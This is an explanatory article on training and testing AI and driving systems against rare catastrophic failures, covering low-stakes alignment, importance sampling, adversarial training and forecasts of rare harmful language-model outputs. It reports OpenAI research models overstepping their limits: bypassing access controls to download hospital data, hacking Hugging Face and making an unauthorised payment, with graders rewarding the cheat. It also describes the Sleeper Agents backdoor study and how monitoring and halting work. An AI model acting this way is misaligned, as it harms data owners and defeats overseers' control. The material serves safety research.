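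*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which the reward was wrong in this way. An OpenAI research model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. The task's automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses as correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued that when a scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. Training on more data graded this way would strengthen the behaviour.

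Harm can also build up through many small steps. Christiano himself gives the example of a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, which an AI system could still make much worse if people did not understand what it was doing. Low stakes are therefore not enough to make a system safe, and the argument still needs a reward that reflects each small harm.

Accumulated bad decisions can also break the first premise. Suppose a system has 1,000 safeguards against a disaster with a loss of 10⁹, and each bad decision removes one. If the aligned model takes over after 999 bad decisions, it can avoid the disaster, so those decisions may have caused almost no loss, whereas the 1,000th causes a loss of 10⁹. The bound ρ therefore has to hold in every situation the system can bring about, including those in which most of the safeguards are gone.

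Finally, some mistakes are large and permanent, and the first premise is false for those. Christiano does not claim otherwise. He divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and proposes solving the low-stakes problem because it is easier. A solution to it would not automatically extend to catastrophes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, caution learned on small gambles carried over only partly to enormous ones.

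### Shah's exchange with Christiano

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, liked the assumption as a way to set aside changes in distribution. But he doubted that it divided the problem especially cleanly. He suggested that one could just as well assume the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function.

Christiano answered that it is unclear what this means when the reward on the training data could extend to a new input in several reasonable ways. Shah meant a reward function that already assigns a value to every possible state of the world, so there is only one correct extension. Christiano asked what form such states would take and how anyone could write down a reward for them.

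They also discussed whether the low-stakes assumption hides a similar difficulty, since it rules out a system that quickly takes control of its own training. Christiano replied that low stakes are a property of the problem people face, so the assumption does not excuse an algorithm that creates high stakes of its own. He conceded that the problem and the algorithm are not fully separate, because the value U_t in his definition depends partly on the training procedure.

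Shah then revised his opinion. He agreed that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI system, which is what researchers are trying to produce. But he liked the low-stakes setting mainly because it requires a reward that is good enough on the training examples, rather than a perfect reward specified beforehand for every situation.

### Traps

A *trap* is a state that permanently limits the reward an agent can get. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty traps pose in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

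Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at each later step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. If it takes the first of the two actions with probability q, it loses q(T − 1) on average when that action leads to Hell, and (1 − q)(T − 1) when it leads to Heaven. At least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller average loss in both worlds. The agent learns which action was right only by taking one, and then it can't go back. An agent that can discover traps only by entering them therefore has no general guarantee against such a loss.

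Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of traps, which are states the agent can't recover from. Some assume that the agent can always recover from an error or that someone resets it after each episode. Others compare the agent with a good policy only on the states the agent reaches. An agent in a trap where every action is equally bad meets this standard perfectly, because a good policy could do no better from there. In a simulator, the agent can be reset, so a trap ruins only one episode. Simulation is therefore a good place to learn about traps, as long as the simulator contains them.

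### Asking a mentor for help

The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a human driver or surgeon, what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The agent's score is the probability of surviving all T steps, which is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one.

A low average risk per step is not enough to make survival likely over many steps. If the risk per step is 1/√T, it tends to zero as T grows, but so does the probability of surviving all T steps, which is about e^(−√T). With T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per step and survival is practically impossible.

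Access to a mentor does not solve the problem by itself. The 2024 paper proves that an agent that asks about a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor is perfectly safe there. The proof divides situations into many sections and chooses the safe action independently for each. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

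Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The agent guesses in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong in about half of those, which makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. If each wrong decision adds an average risk of 0.000025, the chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

A guarantee therefore needs some structure in the mentor's behaviour. Plaut and his co-authors make two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The second, which they call *local generalisation*, is that advice carries over between similar states, so that using the mentor's advice from a state at distance x adds at most Lx to the risk, for some constant L.

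The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and then looks for the nearest state in which the mentor gave that advice. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks before acting. Otherwise it follows its prediction, though it also occasionally asks at random to keep improving its predictions.

The 2025 theorem extends this from survival to reward. It applies to environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. If each state is a point in n dimensions, the expected shortfall relative to the mentor and the expected number of questions are both at most of order

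T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer.

With one dimension and T = 10¹⁰, the agent asks roughly 32 million questions and makes on the order of 300 mistaken predictions without asking. It uses ε = 10⁻⁵, so if L = 1, each mistake adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the risk of an irreparable error, and together they add at most about 0.3%. An irreparable error can lose at most the whole reward of 10¹⁰, so the expected loss is at most about 32 million. The agent can tolerate a few hundred mistakes because it makes them only in familiar situations, where they are unlikely to be irreparable.

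The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. By the same formula, the agent would ask about 35% of decisions in ten dimensions and 89% in a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides asking so many questions, it must observe the full state and compute distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They suggest an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of questions.

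The mentor's performance also limits the guarantee. An earlier result by Kosoy (2019), which Plaut and colleagues discuss, shows that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But the result assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

### Noticing, halting and retraining

The low-stakes argument uses a single number, k, to represent everything that happens between a decision and its correction. In practice, someone has to notice the problem, stop the system and then train a better policy. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show that these steps can take very different amounts of time.

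In July, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was responsible, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems on 19 July and began revoking credentials. It connected the two attacks only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

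A signal shortens the delay only if someone acts on it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that signs of models exploiting security flaws had appeared weeks before the breach, and that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. Other cases took longer to find. Forlini describes an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment that a model made on 26 June and that OpenAI discovered in September.

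OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. None of these time limits starts if the monitor misses the behaviour.

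Stopping a model does not improve its policy. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run. These precautions make training safer, but they can delay a corrected policy.

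The table converts these times into numbers of uses, assuming the running example's rate of 10⁹ uses a day. OpenAI's figures come from research and testing, so the conversion only illustrates the scale.

| Delay | Time | Uses | Expected disasters if the policy keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, as with the cryptocurrency payment | at least 67 days | 67 billion | 670 |
| Alert and decision, under the August targets | up to 1 hour | 42 million | 0.4 |
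| Stopping output after a decision | up to 35 seconds | 400,000 | 0.004 |
| Waiting out a two-week pause in training | 14 days | 14 billion | 140 |

The earlier calculation used k = 10⁴, which at this rate is a delay of less than a second. With a two-week delay, k would exceed the 10¹⁰ decisions in that calculation, so the old policy would make all of them before a retrained one was available.

Halting quickly can prevent most repeats of a disaster, but in the running example the first disaster takes only one use and causes a loss of 10⁹. Reducing that loss means limiting what one decision can do, which is the purpose of containment. OpenAI's August measures include isolating high-risk workloads so that one compromised component does not by itself provide a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes sandboxed environments the main protection during research.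 In the low-stakes argument, containment lowers ρ, while faster monitoring and retraining lower k.

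## Sampling rare states on purpose

If a dangerous state comes up once in 100 million episodes, almost no training episode contains any information about it. Engineers who train in a simulator can make the state occur much more often, then correct the results to account for how rare it really is.

### Importance sampling

Let p(τ) be the true probability of an episode τ, and let f(τ) be any quantity whose average we want, such as the return. Suppose the simulator draws episodes from a different distribution, q. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) gives

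E_p[f(τ)] = Σ_τ p(τ) f(τ) = Σ_τ q(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × f(τ) = E_q[w(τ) f(τ)]

where w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ) is the episode's *weight*. We can therefore sample from q, multiply each result by its weight and take the average. An episode that q makes a thousand times too common counts for a thousandth as much.

In the running example, suppose the engineers adjust the simulator so that half of all episodes reach the dangerous state. Those episodes have a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸, and ordinary episodes a weight of almost exactly 2. If the policy always acts wrongly in the state, each disaster contributes −10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = −20. Half the episodes are disasters, so they lower the average by 10, the correct amount.

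The failure rate also becomes easy to measure. Each episode contributes either 2p or 0 with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both p. The relative error after n episodes is 1/√n instead of 1/√(np), so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 100 episodes instead of 10¹⁰.

The calculation needs the true probability p, which the engineers have to get from another source because the simulated episodes measure only how the policy acts once it is in the state. If they think p is 10⁻⁸ and it is really 10⁻⁷, their estimate of the failure rate will be ten times too low however many episodes they run. Sometimes they can calculate p from more common events. For example, a crash may result from a sequence of manoeuvres, each frequent enough in recorded traffic for its probability to be known.

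### How a bad choice of q fails

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q covers every episode that matters, meaning that q(τ) is positive wherever p(τ)f(τ) is not zero. How much the estimate varies depends on the weights. With μ for the true average, the variance is

(E_q[w² f²] − μ²)/n

When f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the best q produces only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single episode gives that rate exactly. Setting up this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, but some methods approach the distribution gradually.

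Suppose the dangerous state has two possible causes, a sensor fault and a software fault, each with probability 0.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the simulator produces sensor faults in half of all episodes and software faults in none, the estimated failure rate converges to half its true value, with a misleadingly small error bar.

Now suppose the simulator does produce software faults, but with a probability of only 10⁻¹². The estimate is correct on average again, but each software fault has a weight of 5,000, so the variance per episode is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 2,500 times higher than with ordinary sampling. Nobody runs 10¹² episodes, so the engineers will see the same wrong answer and the same small error bar as before.

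Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, observed a failure of this kind. They tested several methods on a simulated car turning left across traffic, with a true crash rate of 6.34%. One baseline produced crashes more often than their own method, yet its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero and barely varied between runs. They suspect it had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

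Long episodes make the weights harder to control, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose another driver chooses between two manoeuvres with equal probability at each step, and the simulator changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. The average squared weight grows by a factor of about 1.04 per step, reaching about 59 after 100 steps and 5 × 10¹⁷ after 1,000.

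*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by changing only the few variables that matter for a crash and sampling the rest naturally. If the simulator changes only five of the 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is 1.2. This suits driving because most accidents involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

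### Gradients from reweighted episodes

The same weights work for the policy gradient:

∇J_train(θ) = E_q[w(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]

If the simulator changes only the environment's behaviour, the policy's action probabilities are the same in p and q and cancel in the weight.

Suppose again that the policy takes the safe action one time in ten when it reaches the dangerous state. The exact gradient for the safe action's parameter is 0.9. An episode in which the policy chooses wrongly now contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ × 0.1 = 2. This happens in 45% of episodes, so the average over all episodes is also 0.9.

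| Batch of 10,000 episodes | Ordinary sampling | Dangerous state in half the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to the dangerous state | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| Typical error in the average return, if the policy always acts wrongly there | about 1,000 | about 0.1 |
| Gradient estimate (true value 0.9) | almost always 0, occasionally about 10,000 | 0.9, give or take 0.01 |

The penalty can stay as large as 10⁹ without causing a destructive jump in the parameters, because the weight shrinks each contribution to an ordinary size. The simulator also keeps producing the dangerous state no matter how safe the policy becomes.

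Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning for events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as a broken cable or a gust of wind. They assumed that the event's true probability, ε, is known and that the simulator can replace it with another value, ε̂. Transitions to a rare event get the weight ε/ε̂, and all others get (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). The algorithm needs no other knowledge of how the environment works.

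The rule starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and adjusts it to match the share of a state's value that comes from rare events. In the running example, where rare events contribute −10 and ordinary ones at most 1, the rule would produce the dangerous state in at least 91% of episodes. Lower and upper limits keep ε̂ away from 0 and 1, so that both kinds of episode still occur.

The main test was a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every four years. The network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off some of the traffic and incurred a large penalty. The algorithm settled on a failure rate of about once every 54 days for each link. Its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while a standard method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

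Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed policy but did not train one. *FIRE* (2022) used the same weights to learn a policy for moving computing services between servers that occasionally fail. It learned the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

### Training on safety-critical moments

In traffic, danger depends on what several drivers do over several seconds, so raising a single probability isn't enough to produce it. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. The other vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a trained neural network. Weighting the crashes to correct for these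 altered probabilities then recovers the crash rate in natural traffic.

Rarity is also a problem when training this network, because most moments on the road do not affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues call a state critical if the other vehicles' choice of manoeuvre affects the probability of a crash. They delete all other states from the training data and connect the critical ones directly, so that information about a crash passes back only through the moments that contributed to it. The deletions do not bias the gradient, by the same reasoning as in Liu and Feng's theorem.

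In a preliminary experiment, the network was trained only to cause as many crashes as possible. It learned to do this when the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

For the full task, the network's reward is based on the variance of the crash estimate, so it is penalised for crashes with large weights. If it also collects its own training data, it can avoid the penalty by no longer causing those crashes, and the test then underestimates the crash rate. Feng and colleagues observed this and prevented it by collecting the data with a fixed policy that tries an adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

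| Test | Tests needed in natural traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These numbers are how many tests it takes to bring the half-width of the confidence interval down to 30% of the estimate. On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the natural ones within the precision of the experiment. Without retraining, the same traffic also tested a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic did.

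The track results are less general than the simulated ones. Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model on the track, because even about 10,000 laps would have been too many for an academic group. The real car drove among virtual vehicles and received their positions by wireless message, so the test could not reveal a crash caused by failing to see another vehicle. The experiments also varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather.

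Xu and colleagues made an earlier attempt at the same problem with accelerated policy evaluation, which treats chance events in the environment as an adversary's moves and gradually learns which moves lead to failure. In a harder version of their intersection, the true crash rate was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The adversary learned to cause a crash in 75% of episodes, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. Ordinary sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

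However, the typical error over five runs was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice the crash rate. An estimate of zero would have had a smaller error, even though the car does sometimes crash. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method finds crashes than that it accurately measures how often they happen.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) trains the sampling distribution with a form of policy gradient. It also considers using several distributions at once so that one can cover failures another misses.

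All these driving methods evaluate a fixed policy. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a successor from the Michigan group that trains the driving policy instead. The researchers trained on near misses as well as crashes, and the announcement reports a 90% improvement in safety on a test track but gives no crash rates. In simulation, near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes, and unlike crashes, they include an action that worked. Estimating a policy gradient requires comparing good and bad actions in similar states, which a batch of only crashes may not allow.

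### Searching for failures and training on them

Engineers can search for failures even when they don't know how probable each situation is. In *adversarial training*, a person or program looks for situations where the current policy fails. The engineers train the policy on those situations, and the search starts again with the new policy.

*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies a driving scene, runs the policy on both versions, and keeps the changes that make the scene more dangerous for that policy. The policy learned more from these changes than from random ones or ones that ignored its weaknesses. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) restricts an adversary to the few moments when an attack could cause an accident, on the grounds that attacks at every time step would make the policy needlessly cautious.

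Training on harder scenarios doesn't always produce a safer policy. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) compares three policies that started from the same point but trained on different mixtures of scenarios. In the same test, the policy trained on the most intense mixture accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. The one trained in the lightest traffic avoided the first conflict but swerved off the road, and the third slowed down early and finished safely. These are single cases and don't show which feature of the training mattered.

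Fixing one failure can also create another. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan group, calls this the "seesaw problem". After the researchers train on variations of a known problem, they find another side of it or a new problem.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) tested how reliable adversarial training can make a classifier. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to block every continuation in which someone was injured. Contractors searched for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. The time a contractor needed to find another failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without assistance, and from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that helped with the search. The training did not reduce performance on ordinary text.

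The classifier had become harder to fool, but a determined person could still do it in under an hour. That is far from reliable for a system in which a single failure would be a catastrophe.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) later showed that adversarial training can also hide a problem. The researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Testers who didn't use the trigger found other prompts that caused the same misbehaviour, and the researchers trained the models to behave well on those. The models then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, because the training had taught them to recognise it more precisely.

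### What unweighted cases no longer measure

Adversarial training normally doesn't weight the failures it finds by their probability, because that probability is unknown. The adversary's success rate measures how well it finds failures, not how often they occur in ordinary use. If an adversary makes a policy fail in 300 of 1,000 attempts, those situations might arise once in 10,000 uses or once in a trillion.

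Leaving out the weights also changes what the policy is trained to do. If half the training episodes reach a state whose true probability is 10⁻⁸, its losses count 50 million times too much. Suppose a policy can't distinguish dangerous episodes from safe ones in advance, and caution lowers reward by 0.1 in every episode but prevents a loss of 1,000 in the dangerous ones. At the true frequency, caution prevents an average loss of only 0.00001 per episode, so it lowers expected reward. In unweighted training it prevents an average loss of 500, so the policy will learn to always be cautious. With the running example's loss of 10⁹, caution raises expected reward with or without the weights. People who care mainly about catastrophes may prefer the unweighted objective, but it no longer estimates J_train.

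*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) trained driving policies on recorded data and compared uniform sampling with several methods that sample critical cases more often. All the targeted methods greatly reduced collisions and departures from the road in simulation, compared with uniform sampling. Selecting cases in which the model was uncertain, or in which the human driver had done something unusual, improved basic safety more than selecting them with handwritten rules. But such methods are limited when examples are extremely scarce. Liu and Feng note that in visual recognition for driving, common objects often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

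A search that finds no failures must also be interpreted carefully. Suppose the engineers retrain the policy in the running example and test it on 10,000 simulated episodes, half of which reach the dangerous state. If the policy acts safely all 5,000 times, the rule of three puts its probability of acting wrongly there at no more than 3/5,000, or 0.0006. Multiplying this by 10⁻⁸, the probability of reaching the dangerous state in one use, gives at most 6 × 10⁻¹² failures per use, or 0.006 a day. An ordinary test would need about 500 billion episodes without a failure to give the same bound.

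The bound covers only that one state. If a second dangerous state is just as probable but the simulator can't produce it, the policy may still cause ten disasters a day. Converting even the first state's bound into failures per day requires knowing p.

### Removing the dangerous action

Engineers can also use fixed safety constraints to prevent the learned policy from taking the dangerous action, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do in their driving planner. If the constraints are right, engineers can train the policy without examples of accidents.

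In the running example, such a constraint would detect the dangerous state and force the safe action. If it missed the state once in 1,000 times, and the policy always took the wrong action when it did, disasters would fall from ten a day to about one every 100 days.

Experiments show large but incomplete reductions in collisions. The review *Graph Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Technology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a learned driving policy limited to actions that had passed a formal safety check. It drove close to the desired speed with almost no collisions.

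*Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* tested a robot moving among people in a corridor and a hospital ward. A safety filter overrode actions that would bring the robot too close to where it expected people to be. The robot collided with a moving person in 1.1% of episodes with the filter and 3.9% without it, compared with 2.7% for a robot trained with a standard algorithm. Most of the remaining errors came from sudden changes in how groups of people moved, which made the forecasts wrong. In 0.3% of episodes, the robot was in such a tight space that no action satisfied the constraints.

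A constraint of this kind requires a definition of an unsafe outcome, a correct view of the current situation and a model of what each action will lead to. It also has to take effect while a safe action still exists. Liu and Feng point out that formal guarantees typically depend on limits on how far the real system can depart from the model, and that these limits are hard to verify for events that almost never occur.

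Engineers who can't write down what makes a state unsafe may try to learn it from data, but they then face the same problem of rare states in finite data. *Safe Autonomous Driving with Latent Dynamics and State-Wise Constraints* trained a model to recognise unsafe situations from images. This kept violations relatively low, but the model sometimes classified unsafe images as safe. Such mistakes are hardest to detect in states that are rare in the data.

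### Knowing where to look

All these methods need someone to know what the rare state looks like or have a way to search for it. Frank and colleagues had to know which events were rare and how often they happened. In the driving tests, a formula flagged the critical moments, and Feng and colleagues require the flagged set to contain every truly critical state. An adversary can find surprising failures, but only in situations it can construct, and only if someone or something can recognise the failures.

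Selecting recorded cases by the model's uncertainty doesn't require anyone to describe the danger in advance, but it can't find a state that is missing from the recordings or one in which the model is confidently wrong. Liu and Feng also mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and treats disagreements as possible rare events. This can reveal situations that no engineer had thought of, but not those in which the driver and the software make the same mistake.

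## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

When a test of n samples produces no failures and nobody knows which states to sample more often, counting gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n by the rule of three. An estimate below that bound needs other evidence. Researchers have looked for it in queries that come close to producing a failure, in answers from a less safe version of the model, and in the structure of the network.

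### How close a query comes to failing

A language model normally samples each token from probabilities it computes, so the same query can get a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour.

Suppose two queries each get a safe answer when tried once, but one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion. Both count as passes, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is far more dangerous. If the behaviour is one specific answer, measuring its probability doesn't require sampling. The model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. One pass through the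 network can therefore measure a probability of 10⁻¹².

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A deployment with far more queries than the test will probably include some that are riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst of n queries will be from a much smaller number m of test queries. Their *Gumbel-tail method* works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
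2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Keep the ten highest scores, and for each one record S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
5. Set S = 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

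For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent is divided by 1.5, from −6 to −4, when the query becomes ten times rarer, and the fitted line repeats this division for every further factor of ten. The forecast elicitation probability is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. An unusual test set can distort these forecasts. If the 10⁻⁴ value had been about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be nearly six times lower.

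Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the test queries rather than only the riskiest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

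| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, the figure was 72%. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% would have to be wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

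The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They had to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling at least 100 answers per query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit.

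All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In practice, attackers adapt their queries to the model, and people find new uses for it. The deployments in the experiments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating that many.

Even without a change in distribution, extrapolation works only if the rare failures continue a pattern that the test queries already show. They may not do so in the running example. If the policy's behaviour in ordinary states gives no information about its behaviour in the dangerous one, the ten riskiest test episodes involve other problems, and a line fitted to them can't predict the disaster.

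### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

A query might produce many different harmful answers, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate their total probability in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests that were not specially worded to get round the models' safety training, and a trained judge model scored the answers.

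| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one answer in 10,000 as harmful, so most of the model's answers may still have been safe. The judge's mistakes could inflate this share. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would count even for a perfectly safe model. The judge is probably more reliable than that, because only 17.9% of requests counted for Olmo-3-7B, and a false alarm rate above about one in 50,000 on that model's answers would have produced a higher percentage.

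Taking 10,000 samples for every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model and then reweight them. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 10⁻⁴, and the less safe version gives the same answers a thousand times as often. Then 500 samples from the less safe version will contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 10⁻⁴. If the 500 samples came from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

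On tests of misuse and misalignment, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviour. But 10,000 ordinary samples contain on average only one example of an event with probability 10⁻⁴, which is too few to check estimates much below that level. The comparison also left out queries where ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. As with any importance sampling, the estimate will usually be too low if the less safe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original model would give.

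Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest paraphrase. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk from other wordings of the same request.

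Estimates for many queries are more informative. If a share F(τ) of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the paraphrased requests and accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. Predicting risk in a real deployment would be harder, because there would be far more than 2.3 times as many queries as in the evaluation, and they would not be paraphrases from the same collection.

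The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test these extensions.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) seeks a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer instead of a best estimate. A model writes its answer token by token, so the possible answers form a branching tree. The paper's algorithm uses the model's internal features to find the branches most likely to lead to harm and explores those first. It gave useful lower bounds even when the probability of harm was extremely small. Such a bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show that a model is safe, because the true probability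 may be much higher.

### Estimating a failure without an example

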